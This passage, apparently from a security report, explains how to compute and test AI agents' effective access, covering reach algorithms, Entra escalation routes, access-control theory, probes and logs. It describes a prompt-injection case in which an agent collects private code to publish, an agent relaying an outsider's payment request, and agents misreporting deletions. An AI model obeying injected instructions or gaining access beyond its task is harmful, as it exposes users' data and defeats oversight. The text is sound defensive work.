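The budget also limits an agent that ignores the prices. In a second example, an injected instruction tells the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows read access to eight private projects before the budget stops it, and the ceiling blocks it from publishing the code. The budget alone would have been a weak defence, because an agent can disclose a secret within seconds of reading it.

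The guarantee holds only if every route to the data passes through the system that issues access. The ceiling would not limit an agent that found a key in a file, as the one at PocketOS did. It would also block some legitimate work. For example, an employee who had read outside comments and then wanted to move private code into a public project would need a special exception from the owner.

Nobody has yet tested whether planners respond to such prices. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary more than 30% of the time, so there is room for improvement. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, stating an action's payoff strongly affected what agents did, and stating a cost might work in the same way. But a planner could also ignore the prices, or save its budget by leaving the task unfinished. Parkinson and colleagues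 suggest comparing agents that receive no information, a plain instruction to use as little access as possible, visible prices, or visible prices with an enforced budget. If access fell only in the last group, the reduction would be due to enforcement, and showing prices to the planner would add little.

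## Computing effective access from configuration

The formula *E*(*t*) = *T*(*t*) ∩ *S*(*t*) ∩ *R*(*t*) gives the effective access of one tool, but no single settings page lists all three sets. A reviewer has to collect them from the agent platform, the company's directory of accounts and the application. The reviewer must also check whether the agent could use its access to get more.

### The procedure

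1. List the agents and every tool each agent has.
2. For each tool, find the account under which it runs. If the tool uses end-user credentials, choose a requester first.
3. Expand the account. Collect its groups, any groups that contain those groups, its roles, and whatever colleagues have shared with it. The rights from all of these, minus any denials, make up *R*(*t*).
4. Keep only the (operation, object) pairs that the connector can request and the token's scopes cover.
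5. Take the union over all the agent's tools.
6. Look for pairs in the result that can change somebody's access. Add the rights the agent could create with them, and repeat steps 3 to 5 until nothing changes.

Steps 1 to 5 give the agent's effective access, or *direct reach*. Step 6 gives its *indirect reach*, which is its direct reach plus everything else it could do by using its present access to gain more.

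A program can carry out steps 2 to 6 on a graph whose nodes are accounts, groups, roles and objects. Some edges mean "is a member of" or "can sign in as". Others lead to an object and are labelled with the operations they allow on it.

```text
direct_reach(agent, requester, graph):
    E = empty set
    for each tool t of agent:
        a = account that t runs under when requester asks
        H = a, plus every node that a reaches through
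            "is a member of" and "can sign in as" edges
        R = pairs that the nodes in H allow, minus denials
        E = E ∪ (T(t) ∩ S(t) ∩ R)
    return E

indirect_reach(agent, requester, graph):
    G = copy of graph
    E = empty set
    repeat:
        E = E ∪ direct_reach(agent, requester, G)
        new = edges that some pair in E could create and G lacks
        add new to G
    until new is empty
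    return E
```

The loop only adds edges, and a fixed set of accounts and objects can have only so many, so it always stops. But it may overestimate the agent's reach, which in a security review is usually safer than underestimating it. For example, if joining one group automatically ends membership of another, the agent can never hold both groups' rights at once, yet the loop counts them together.

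The line that computes `new` is the difficult one, because the reviewer has to know how each operation can change other people's access. Adding a member to a group, sharing a file and assigning a role are obvious cases. Creating a token for another account adds a "can sign in as" edge. The role of the default account for Ray on Vertex AI would have allowed this. Reading a file that contains a key also adds this edge if the agent has a tool, such as a command shell, that can send requests with the key.

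### A workflow that changes a group

Suppose Priya's agent has a second tool, a workflow that runs under a service account and adds her to the group for an old project archive. The group can read 2,000 files, none of which Priya or Tom can currently read.

In the first round of the loop, the read tool runs as Priya and reaches 4,000 files. The workflow tool runs as the service account and contributes one pair, (add Priya, archive group). That pair can change access, so the program adds an edge from Priya to the group. In the second round, Priya's expanded account includes the group, and the read tool reaches 6,000 files. No pair in the result can create another edge, so the loop stops.

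A reviewer who examined the tools one at a time would correctly find that one can read 4,000 files and the other can read none. The reviewer would miss another 2,000 files that the agent can read only by using the two tools together.

An attempt to read any of those 2,000 files would fail today, so they become part of the agent's effective access only after the workflow has run. A report should therefore give direct and indirect reach as separate figures and mention any approval the agent needs to get from one to the other. If a manager has to confirm each addition to the group, the agent gains access to the 2,000 files only if that manager approves.

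### Excess over the requester and over the task

Excess access has two measures, one for each useful baseline. Let *R*(*u*) be the pairs that the requester *u* may perform, and let *D* be the agent's assigned authority.

- *Excess over requester* = |*E* \ *R*(*u*)|, the number of pairs that the agent can perform and the requester cannot.
- *Excess over task* = |*E* \ *D*|, the number of pairs that the agent can perform and the task does not need.

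For Tom's question about parental leave, *D* contains the 40 policy files. Tom can read 500 of Priya's 4,000 files and none of the archive.

| | Files the agent can read | Excess over requester (Tom) | Excess over task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reach | 4,000 | 4,000 − 500 = 3,500 | 4,000 − 40 = 3,960 |
| Indirect reach | 6,000 | 6,000 − 500 = 5,500 | 6,000 − 40 = 5,960 |

These figures count only reading. The workflow adds one more pair to every cell, assuming that Tom cannot change the group himself.

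Excess over requester depends on who is asking. For a guest with no rights in the file store, the excess would be 4,000 files directly and 6,000 indirectly. If a whole company shares an agent, the reviewer can run the calculation once for each group of staff with the same rights and report the largest result.

The baseline for an agent's indirect reach should be the requester's own indirect reach. If Tom could join the archive group whenever he liked, the agent would give him little that he couldn't get alone. Tom's indirect reach, however, is the same 600 files he can read now.

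Since the calculation needs only configuration data, the reviewer can also work out what a change would achieve before anyone makes it.

| Change to Priya's agent | Direct reach | Indirect reach | Indirect excess over Tom | Indirect excess over task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the workflow | 4,000 | 4,000 | 3,500 | 3,960 |
| Run the read tool on Tom's sign-in | 600 | 600 | 0 | 560 |
| Keep Priya's sign-in but limit the read tool to the 40 policy files | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

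Removing the workflow removes the indirect route but leaves most of the excess access. When the agent uses Tom's sign-in and Tom makes the request, the workflow gives it no additional access, because the workflow adds Priya to the group, not Tom. When Priya makes the request, the agent can still reach 6,000 files.

After the changes to the read tool, Tom can still trigger the workflow and so give Priya access to 2,000 files that nobody has decided she should read. The file counts don't show this, so reviewers should list by name every pair that changes access, however few there are.

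### Finding the agents and their accounts

For Copilot Studio, much of steps 1 and 2 can be done by searching an inventory. Microsoft's security product, Defender, has a folder of ready-made queries about agents. Microsoft lists two of them, "Published Agents with Author Authentication" and "MCP Tool with Maker Credentials", for author authentication.

Other queries in the folder find tools for which the "Credentials to use" setting does not reliably show effective access. One looks for passwords and keys that makers have typed directly into an agent. A tool that uses one of these has the rights of the account it belongs to. Another query finds agents that call a connector's web address with a general HTTP request instead of using the connector. For these agents, the connector's list of operations does not describe *T*(*t*), so the reviewer has to examine the request.

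Besides Copilot Studio agents, newer versions of the inventory include agents built with Microsoft's Foundry platform, agents on some other companies' clouds, and local agents that Defender discovers on staff computers, according to Microsoft. Microsoft's reference page for the newer table describes a column that records whether an agent is available to everyone, to certain groups or to individuals. This helps a reviewer choose the requesters for whom to calculate the excess.

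A query can return nothing even when some agents use their makers' credentials. Microsoft warns that queries on the original table return nothing if the company hasn't deployed the services that fill it. According to Microsoft's *Discover and protect your Copilot Studio AI Agents (Preview)*, a company needs either an Agent 365 licence or licences for both Defender for Cloud Apps and Copilot Studio, and must opt in to preview features. Microsoft is also moving the inventory to a new table and says it will update the queries it publishes, but a company's own saved queries may still refer to the old table. Reviewers can guard against false empty results by first checking that the inventory contains an agent they know exists.

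Maester, a collection of automated tests for Microsoft's cloud services, includes a narrower check that a company can run on a schedule. The check, *MT.1118*, flags agents whose connector tools use author authentication, with a recommendation to switch them to user authentication. It assigns the same "Medium" severity to Priya's file reader and to a tool that only looks up a support phone number, so it can't rank agents by how much they expose.

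Neither the Defender queries nor the Maester check reaches step 3. They can show that an agent runs as Priya, but not that Priya can read 4,000 files.

### Expanding an account in Entra

Some of the data for step 3 is in Entra, Microsoft's directory, but the administrator's web portal doesn't show it all in one place. The security company Quarkslab reports that an account's page omits roles the account holds through a group. An account could therefore have the powers of a Global Administrator, the most powerful role in the directory, without that role appearing on its page.

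Ownership can also give a user access that their assigned roles don't show. An application in Entra has a registration, which serves as its template, and a service principal, which holds its permissions inside one organisation. In Quarkslab's example, a user with no special role owns the registration of an application whose service principal is a Global Administrator. As the owner, the user can create new credentials for the application, sign in as it, and do anything a Global Administrator can do.

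Some applications accept another program's identity in place of a password. If an application trusts a virtual machine's identity, whoever controls that machine can act as the application without stealing a secret. An agent hosted on the machine might therefore gain rights that don't appear in its own settings.

A few application permissions in Microsoft Graph matter mainly because of the other rights they can create. Quarkslab singles out three:

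| Permission | What an application can do with it |
|---|---|
| `RoleManagement.ReadWrite.Directory` | Assign any directory role to any account, including Global Administrator |
| `AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All` | Assign any application permission to any account without an administrator's approval |
| `Application.ReadWrite.All` | Add a secret or certificate to any application and then act as that application |

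An agent with one of these permissions might be unable to open any document directly but still be able to reach most of the organisation indirectly. In the pseudocode, these permissions are pairs that create many edges at once.

Quarkslab wrote an open-source program, QAZPT, to follow such routes. It works in four stages:

1. It downloads the users, applications, service principals and role definitions from Microsoft Graph and keeps a local copy.
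2. It builds a graph in which each node carries its own roles and permissions.
3. Five separate modules add edges for the ways in which one account can control another: ownership, the link between a registration and its service principal, trusted outside identities, powerful directory roles, and powerful Graph permissions.
4. It adds up what each node can reach and records where every inherited permission came from.

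Circular routes would complicate the last stage. If two applications own each other, each can use the other's rights, so QAZPT merges them into a single node before adding up rights. The loop in the pseudocode reaches the same answer more slowly, by repeating until a pass adds nothing new.

QAZPT is a proof of concept, and Quarkslab names several gaps in it. The tool includes directory roles that an account holds through a group, but not application permissions held that way. It ignores roles in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and roles that people switch on only when they need them. Its list of powerful roles and permissions is also incomplete. Because of these gaps, finding no route is weaker evidence than finding one.

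For Priya's agent, the larger gap is that QAZPT covers roles and permissions, not files. It might report `Files.Read.All`, but it would not produce the figure of 4,000 files. None of its five kinds of edge represents a sign-in stored in Power Platform or a workflow that changes a group. The reviewer would have to identify the files from the store's own access lists and read the workflow to find out what it does.

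BloodHound, an older and better-known program, also maps routes through Entra. Comparing it with its own tool, Quarkslab says BloodHound is designed to find a path from one account to another, not to total the permissions each account ends up with, and that questions about particular permissions usually require a specialised query language. A reviewer may want both the total, to rank agents, and the path, to show an administrator which link to remove.

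Amazon's cloud needs different tools because several policies can apply to one request, as with the user Nikhil, who could retrieve a secret that his boundary didn't mention. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer can examine the policies on a resource, such as a storage bucket, and report outside accounts that could reach it, so the reviewer doesn't have to interpret those policies by hand. However, a review of an agent starts from an account rather than a resource. The tool also examines only the current policies, so the reviewer still has to work out whether the agent could change one.

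### When no program can find the answer

Step 6 is a version of the question of whether a given party can ever obtain a right that it doesn't have now. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) called this the safety question in *Protection in Operating Systems* and proved that no program can answer it for every possible system.

Their model is a table with a row for each *subject*, such as a user or a running program, and a column for each object. Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. Priya's workflow would be a command that tests whether the caller may run it and then adds her membership of the archive group to the table.

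A table is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can ever put that right into a cell that lacked it. The proof that this is undecidable turns the table into a computer:

1. Take any Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape.
2. Represent each square of the tape by a subject, and let each subject "own" the next one.
3. Record the symbol on a square as a right that its subject has over itself. Record the machine's current state in the same way, on the square it is reading.
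4. Write commands that copy the machine's moves. When the machine runs off the end of the tape used so far, a command creates a new subject.
5. Choose the machine's final state as the right in question. Some cell gains that right exactly when the machine reaches its final state.

No program can decide for every Turing machine whether the machine will reach its final state, so no program can decide safety for every table and set of commands. Harrison and colleagues add that there is even a single set of commands for which no program can decide safety for every starting table.

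The result depends on how much the commands can do. If they can't create anything, the question becomes decidable, but Harrison and colleagues show that it can still be too slow to answer in practice. If each command makes only one change, an algorithm can answer the question, though they considered this case too restricted to describe real systems. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found that one of Harrison and colleagues' arguments about this case relied on the false assumption that an analysis could treat these systems as ones in which rights only accumulate.

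The loop in the pseudocode avoids the difficulty by assuming that rights are never removed and that nobody creates new accounts or objects. As a result, it can overstate access when rights are removed, as in the case of the two groups, or understate it when new accounts or objects are created.

### A model that programs can solve

The *take-grant* model allows unlimited creation and still has a fast answer. Bishop (1988), in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, sets out its four rules for changing a graph of rights:

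- *Take*: if *x* has the "take" right over *y*, then *x* can acquire any right that *y* has.
- *Grant*: if *x* has the "grant" right over *y*, then *x* can give *y* any right that *x* has.
- *Create*: *x* can create a new node and give itself any rights over it.
- *Remove*: *x* can give up rights that it has.

Priya's workflow fits these rules. Group membership works like a "take" right because a member can use any right the group has. The service account has the "take" right over the archive group and a "grant" right over Priya's account. It grants her the "take" right over the group, and she then takes the group's right to read the 2,000 files.

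Whether *x* can ever acquire a right depends only on the current graph. Somebody must already have the right, and a suitable chain of "take" and "grant" edges must connect that party to *x*. A program can search for such a chain in time proportional to the size of the graph. Lipton and Snyder published the original method in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (1977).

The answer assumes that every active party cooperates. This is reasonable for the service account, which runs the workflow whenever the agent calls it, but much less reasonable for Lena, who administers the file store. She could give Tom access to everything, so a search that included her possible grants would count all 10,000 files as reachable by Tom.

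Harrison and colleagues suggested deleting trusted people from the table before the analysis. Li and Tripunitara (2005), in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, consider this a mistake, because somebody else could still gain access through a trusted party. They keep trusted parties in the model and assume only that these parties start no changes themselves. By that standard, Lena can be on the trusted list, but the workflow's service account can't, however reliable it is, because it makes a change each time the agent requests one.

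Li and Tripunitara also argue that people have read too much into the 1976 result. They studied an early scheme in which owners decide who else may use their files and may pass that ownership on. It, too, allows unlimited new objects, but their algorithm decides its safety in time that grows with the cube of the input's size, which they consider efficient.

Ordinary file sharing is closer to the scheme that Li and Tripunitara studied than to a system that can simulate any computer. For most business applications, the bigger obstacle is finding out what the rules are. The route to the archive exists because of one workflow, and no general algorithm will find that route unless someone has entered the workflow in the graph.

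Agents that write their own code or workflows are harder to assess, because they can add new rules after the review. For these agents, the reviewer can judge the worst case by the account's rights, as with the Python tools on Vertex AI.

Bishop's paper also covers information that spreads without anyone gaining a right, as when Priya's agent tells Tom what a salary file contains. Under Bishop's "pass" rule, if a party can read one thing and write to another, information may flow from the first to the second, and an implicit "read" edge is added to the model. The rule gives Tom an edge to every file the agent can read, although his entry in the file store's access lists stays the same. A check of Tom's own permissions would therefore miss what he gains through the agent, but excess over requester counts it.

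### Reach across several agents

The calculation so far covers one agent. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes assessing agents together, because one agent may be able to influence another that has different rights. It defines an agent's *effective autonomy* as the union of its own permitted actions and those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others.

Two agents can influence each other if they can communicate. One can also influence another by writing to something the other reads, such as a request queue. Parisel treats communication as two-way even when only one agent gives orders, because the reply may contain planted instructions.

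Not every such contact counts. Parisel arranges the company's resources in a tree of divisions and departments and defines the distance between two resources as:

*d* = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

*D* is the tree depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. *F* ranges from 1 to 2 and is higher for more sensitive data. For each pair of agents in contact, the method finds the largest distance between the resources they use. It includes the link only if that distance reaches a threshold the company sets.

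In the paper's example, Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, which is at depth 1. Two sensitive resources, one in each department, are 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875 apart, and Parisel sets the threshold at that value. Two equally sensitive resources in different parts of Finance are only 1.75 × 1/32, or about 0.055, apart.

A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions. No agent's effective autonomy may contain two actions further apart than a set limit. The company must have authorised every link. No combination of linked agents may defeat an approval or join areas the company wants to keep separate.

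The condition on approvals is the most useful part of the proposal. In one case, an agent requests a release and writes the supporting evidence to a queue. A second agent reads the queue and decides whether to approve the release. Both agents stay within the distance limit, and the requesting agent has no right to approve anything. But it can shape the evidence behind the decision, so the method flags the pair. A reviewer who saw only a list of each agent's permissions would have no reason to consider the two agents together.

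However, the threshold can exclude serious cases. One is the agent described earlier that reads invoices by email and passes an outsider's payment request to a finance agent. If both agents use only resources within Finance, the distance between them is about 0.055, so the example's threshold of 0.21875 removes the link. Parisel leaves such local contacts to ordinary access controls, but in this case those controls would allow the payment. A company that wants to calculate combined reach should set the threshold to 0, which keeps every contact.

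Distance also does not depend on which operation the agent performs. Reading a file and deleting it happen at the same place in the tree, so Parisel gives the two actions a distance of 0 and acknowledges this as a limitation. The two excess measures count pairs of operation and object, so they better describe what one agent could damage.

Effective autonomy also leaves out rights that agents could create. If the company listed Priya's workflow as a second agent, the union would gain only the workflow's one action, which is to add her to the archive group. It would not include the 2,000 files, because no agent has permission to read them yet. The loop in the pseudocode finds those files but doesn't cover other agents. A reviewer can combine the methods by treating "send a request to another agent" as another kind of edge and then running the loop.

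The combined figure includes access that depends on how other agents behave. Suppose Priya's agent could write to a folder that the payroll agent reads. Its reach would then include all 3,600 payslips, even though the payroll agent might ignore anything it found in the folder. The file store will accept a read request from Priya's account every time, but another agent's response depends on its model and the checks around it. A report should therefore list reach through other agents on its own line.

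Parisel illustrates the method with one invented company and does not test it on real agents. A company using the method must supply the tree, the sensitivity labels, the approval relationships and the thresholds, and the accuracy of the result depends on those inputs. The calculation may also have to compare up to *n*(*n* − 1)*m*² pairs of actions for *n* agents with *m* actions each. A hundred agents with 4,000 actions each would need up to 158 billion comparisons, so a company would probably have to work with folders instead of individual files.

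## Testing effective access with probes and logs

By calculation, Priya's agent can read 4,000 files directly. That figure depends on the access lists, scopes and settings the reviewer collected, and on whether the software applies them as documented. To check it, the reviewer has to send real requests and see which ones succeed.

The inventory may be out of date if, for example, a manager has shared a folder with Priya since the reviewer exported the access lists. A platform may also enforce a rule in only one channel, as Entra does with its rules for connector calls made in Teams.

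A connector may also reach data in ways its documentation doesn't describe. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of an agent that looks for documents similar to the user's question. If the search component doesn't check the user's rights against each document's access list, the agent can return a salary file the user isn't allowed to read.

### A differential probe

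A *differential probe* makes the same request twice, once through the agent and once directly from the requester's own account, and compares the results. It uses marker files, harmless files that each contain a unique random string. To test Priya's agent, the reviewer creates a test account with the same rights as Tom's and takes the following steps.

1. Plant four marker files with different access lists.
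2. Open each file from an account that has access, to confirm that it exists.
3. Try to open each file directly from the test account.
4. From the same account, ask the agent for the string in each file, using the same wording and a new conversation each time.
5. Compare the two sets of results.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 from an account with fewer rights, such as a guest's.

The table shows what to expect if the agent's tool can request any file and its scopes cover reading.

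| Who can open the marker file | Test account, directly | Agent on the test account's sign-in | Agent on Priya's sign-in | Agent on an organisation-wide application permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The test account but not Priya | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Priya but not the test account | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Only administrators | No | No | No | Yes |

The three credentials produce different patterns, so four files are enough to tell them apart. If the agent returns a string that the test account could not read directly, it has excess access relative to that requester. The reviewer can test editing without risking real documents by asking the agent to add a line to each marker file.

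Finding the random string in an answer also shows that the agent obtained it during the test, since a model can't have learned a newly generated string in training. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a set of security tests for agents, places a secret marker where the requester has no access and runs a paired control without the marker. In Priya's company, the reviewer could delete the marker file and ask again. If the string still appears, the agent may be reading a stored copy.

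### Testing the tool without the model

If the agent refuses to give the test account the string from the restricted file, that doesn't show that the agent can't access the file. The model may have read the file and withheld the string, or it may never have called the tool. The same request might succeed with different wording or after a model update.

The reviewer should therefore repeat the probe without the model by sending the file's identifier directly to the tool, using the same connection and test account. If the platform doesn't allow this, the reviewer can instead run a fixed workflow that uses the connection. If the tool returns the file, the agent has effective access to it, regardless of the model's reply in the chat.

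*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that a system must check the permissions of everyone involved before any content reaches the model. A test at the tool layer shows whether the system does.

The conversation test is still useful because it can reveal routes the reviewer didn't know about. If the agent gives the string in the chat but the file-reading tool denies the request, the agent must have obtained it some other way, perhaps through a search index or a second tool.

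### A gap between two routes to the same data

In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) ran probes of this kind on MemClaw, their own service where agents store and share notes. Customers can group their agents into "fleets" and limit a note to one fleet or one agent.

The test used four fleets of six agents. One agent in each fleet stored two secrets, one for its fleet and one for itself, each with a unique marker. All 24 agents then looked for all eight secrets, for a total of 192 probes. Under the access rules, 28 should have succeeded and 164 should have failed.

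Search returned the secret in 72 of the 164 forbidden cases and failed to return it in 4 of the 28 permitted ones. Fetching a secret by its identifier worked in all 192 cases, but these probes used a key that covers everything the customer owns, so that result alone didn't prove a fault.

The researchers therefore tried again with a key tied to a single agent. The agent's trust level did not allow it to read other fleets' notes, but it still fetched one. The service had identified the agent correctly, but the code that fetched notes checked only that the note belonged to the agent's customer. A reviewer who worked out the agent's access from the documented trust levels would have concluded that it could not read the note.

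The fault was fixed the next day. In a repeat test, agents below the required trust level failed in all 36 attempts to read another fleet's notes, and agents at that level succeeded in all 36 of theirs. The successes help rule out a service outage, which would also have produced 36 failures.

The repaired service returns error 404, "not found", for a forbidden request, which is also the usual response for a file that doesn't exist. A reviewer should therefore first open each marker file from an account that has access, to confirm that the file exists. A failed search doesn't prove that access is blocked either. In another of the team's experiments, agents failed to find a note they were entitled to see in 3 of 120 cases because it ranked too low in the search results.

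### Estimating access from a sample

Marker files show which kinds of file an agent can reach, but not how many. To estimate the number, the reviewer can draw a random sample from a complete list of the store's files, which Lena, the store's administrator, can supply. A list made by the agent's own search would leave out the files that the search can't find.

Suppose the reviewer picks 300 of the 10,000 files at random and requests each one through the agent's tool. The tool returns 120 of them, so the estimated share *p* is 120/300, or 40%. The usual 95% interval for a sample of *n* files is:

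*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* = 0.4 and *n* = 300, the margin is about 5.5 percentage points. The estimate is therefore 4,000 files, with an interval of about 3,450 to 4,550. This agrees with the figure calculated for Priya's sign-in, and would rule out the possibility that the agent was limited to Tom's 600 files or could read all 10,000.

The reviewer can use the same sample to estimate how far the agent's access exceeds the requester's. The reviewer tries the 120 files directly from the test account and can open 15 of them. The other 105 are 35% of the sample, so the reviewer estimates that Tom can reach 3,500 files only through the agent, with an interval of about 2,960 to 4,040.

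A random sample is a poor way to check a small group of sensitive files. If the store holds 50 payroll files, there is about a 22% chance that a random sample of 300 files will miss them all, so the reviewer should test all 50 separately. The test may expose real documents to the reviewer, so it should record only whether each request succeeded and discard the contents.

### Why zero successes do not prove zero access

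Suppose the tool returns none of the 300 files sampled at random from the 10,000. If the agent could read 100 of the 10,000, a sample of this size would still miss all of them about 5% of the time. The agent is therefore unlikely to have access to many more than 100 files, but those 100 could include the whole payroll folder.

Even this limit holds only if the test worked. An expired sign-in, a cap on requests or a disabled tool can also cause 300 failures. The reviewer should include some files the agent is known to reach, such as the policy files, and discard the run if those requests fail.

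The result also applies only to the route and requests that the reviewer tried. In a separate search test by Margalit and colleagues, agents looked for other fleets' notes and found none in 80 attempts (95% interval 0 to 4.6%). But search on the same service had returned 72 of the 164 forbidden secrets in their main experiment. The interval accounts for chance variation among similar requests but not for differences between kinds of request.

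### Recovering the requester from logs

Tests show what an agent could do, but finding out what it did requires logs. If an investigator wants to know who asked for a salary file, the file store's log may not show this, because it records the account whose credential came with the request.

| Credential | Who appears in the file store's log | What the log leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Priya's stored sign-in | Priya | Whether Priya or the agent opened the file, and who asked |
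| Service account | The service account | Who asked, and which agent if several share the account |
| Tom's delegated token, with no agent named | Tom | Whether Tom or an agent opened the file |
| Tom's delegated token, with the agent named | Tom, and the agent if the store logs that field | Which conversation led to the request |

Some applications also log an identifier for the software that connected, which may show that the call came from an agent platform.

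Obsidian Security's *Maker Mode Security* (2026) describes a Copilot Studio agent that uses an administrator's sign-in to Salesforce, a system for customer records. Salesforce logs a valid administrator session and Copilot Studio separately logs a user starting the agent, but neither log connects the two events. Obsidian sells a product that connects them.

An investigator could try to match the logs by time. This works if Tom was the only person using the agent at 10:14. If five people were using it and Priya was also working in the file store, the times alone won't show whose question led to the salary file.

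Microsoft recommends recording these fields for every action:

- the agent's identity, the role it used and its effective scope
- the resource and the action
- the user on whose behalf the agent acted, if there was one
- the time
- a correlation ID, which is the same identifier in the records of the agent platform, the tool call and the application

At Priya's company, the investigator can take the correlation ID from the file store's entry for 10:14, find it in the platform's log and read Tom's name in the user field. This works only if the connector passes the ID along and the file store saves it. The reviewer can check this with a marker file. After the test account obtains the marker through the agent, a colleague who doesn't know which account made the request tries to identify the account from the logs.

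Testing effective access requires a record of the agent's tool calls and the authorization decisions, as well as its answers. An agent can read a salary file and never mention it, or say that it deleted a file when the call failed. Microsoft calls a transcript without these records useless for forensics.

Once a log links each file to a requester, the company can also search it for cases where people read files they had no right to read. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* suggests recording the user, the query and the document together and checking whether the user was allowed to read each document. The check should use the rights the user had at the time. If Tom joined the finance team yesterday, a check against his current rights would miss a finance file he read last week without permission.

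### Used permissions and granted permissions

Every successful call in a log proves that the agent had the necessary access at the time. If nobody has removed any rights since, the logged operations and files are a lower bound on effective access. The bound can be very low. For example, Priya's agent opens few of its 4,000 files when staff ask only about leave and expenses.

Logs are also a poor guide to which rights an agent needs. Suppose staff ask about carrying over unused leave only in December. If in October the company removed access to every file the agent had not opened in the past 90 days, the agent would lose the leave policy and be unable to answer those questions in December. A log shows only past use, whereas Microsoft considers a permission unused if the application doesn't call the operations it allows "when used as intended".

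Some tools derive permissions from past activity. GitHub (2023) released one that monitors *workflows* (automated jobs that build and test software) and recommends the minimum permissions for each. If no release fails during monitoring, the tool can't observe a step that runs only after a failed release.

Reading the code avoids this problem for ordinary software. Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, examined 789 open-source applications built on AWS Lambda, a service that runs short programs called functions. Their tool finds each call to a cloud service in the source code, looks up the permission it requires and compares those permissions with the ones the developer granted. They found that 47.7% of the applications had permissions their code did not need. The average application had 418.75 permissions and needed 1.55.

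The second comparison may exaggerate the excess. In one of the paper's case studies, a photo application has 18 functions with 29 permissions each, or 522 in total. The tool would leave each function with 22, which the paper reports as a fall from 522 to 22, or 95.8%. But the 18 functions would still have 396 permissions in total, so the actual reduction is 24%. If the averages use the same method, they overstate the difference too. The 47.7% figure doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on whether an application had any excess.

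This method can't replace logs for an agent, because the files it needs don't appear in its code.

### Where the common figures come from

People often cite three figures as evidence that excess access is widespread: that identities use 1% of their permissions, that 99.8% of about 447,000 GitHub workflows have too many permissions, and that 90% of AI agents have excessive permissions. Parkinson and colleagues cite the first two together.

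| Figure | What it counted | Where | Public method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Permissions used, as a share of permissions granted | Cloud accounts of people and software, in over 500 risk assessments | No |
| 99.8% | Workflow files that did not set their own permissions | 447,238 workflows on GitHub, collected up to July 2021 | Yes |
| 90% | Agents described as "over-permissioned", with no definition | Not stated | No |

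The 1% figure comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023), although people often cite a Microsoft blog post (2023) for it. The report covers Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It doesn't explain how Microsoft chose the organisations or calculated the percentage, and it promotes a Microsoft product for reducing permissions.

Other findings in the report help explain why the figure is so low. More than 60% of the identities had used none of their permissions in 90 days, and more than half were "super admins" with access to everything. The figure also partly reflects how finely the cloud companies divide their permissions. The three clouds have over 40,000 between them, so an administrator who held all of them and used 400 different ones would still be using only 1%.

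Similar counts suggest that most cloud permissions go unused, but the exact percentage depends on who is counting and how. Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found that more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions, and Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* put the share of permissions used at 2%. According to Dark Reading's *Cloud Apps Still Demand Way More Privileges Than They Use*, the security company Permiso found that share to be 5.3% across all users and roles.

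*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) counted 99.8% of the workflow files it studied as overprivileged because they had no `permissions` field. Only 900 files, or 0.2%, had one. At the time, a workflow could write to its project's code by default, and a developer could use the field to change this.

It therefore measured how many developers had left a default setting alone, not how many workflows needed less access. Some workflows need write access, for example to publish a release. The sample probably contained more of these than usual, because the researchers found projects by looking for actions that workflows had taken on GitHub.

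Developers also had little time to change the setting, since GitHub (2021) announced the field in April 2021, about three months before data collection ended. At the same time, GitHub let administrators make read-only access the default for a whole project or organisation, and a count of workflow files would miss that choice. The 99.8% figure is a reliable count of a default that GitHub has since partly changed. In February 2023, GitHub (2023) made read-only the default for new organisations that don't belong to a larger enterprise account, and left existing ones unchanged.

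The 90% figure is the only one of the three about AI agents, and it has the weakest support. The earliest source found for it is Obsidian Security's September 2025 press release launching a product for controlling agents. In it, the chief executive says that 90% of agents "are over-permissioned", without saying how many agents the figure is based on, how the company chose them or what counts as over-permissioned.

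According to the same release, agents in customers' systems typically had ten times more permissions than needed "when mapped against real user privileges and entitlements", which suggests a comparison with users' rights. Obsidian Security's *Least Privilege for AI Agents* (2026) repeats the tenfold figure but compares agents' access with what their workflows require. An agent using Tom's sign-in would count as over-permissioned only by the second comparison.

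Obsidian doesn't define too much access, so nobody else can repeat its count, and a company can't use it to estimate how many of its own agents have too much. Obsidian may well have seen many such agents among its customers.
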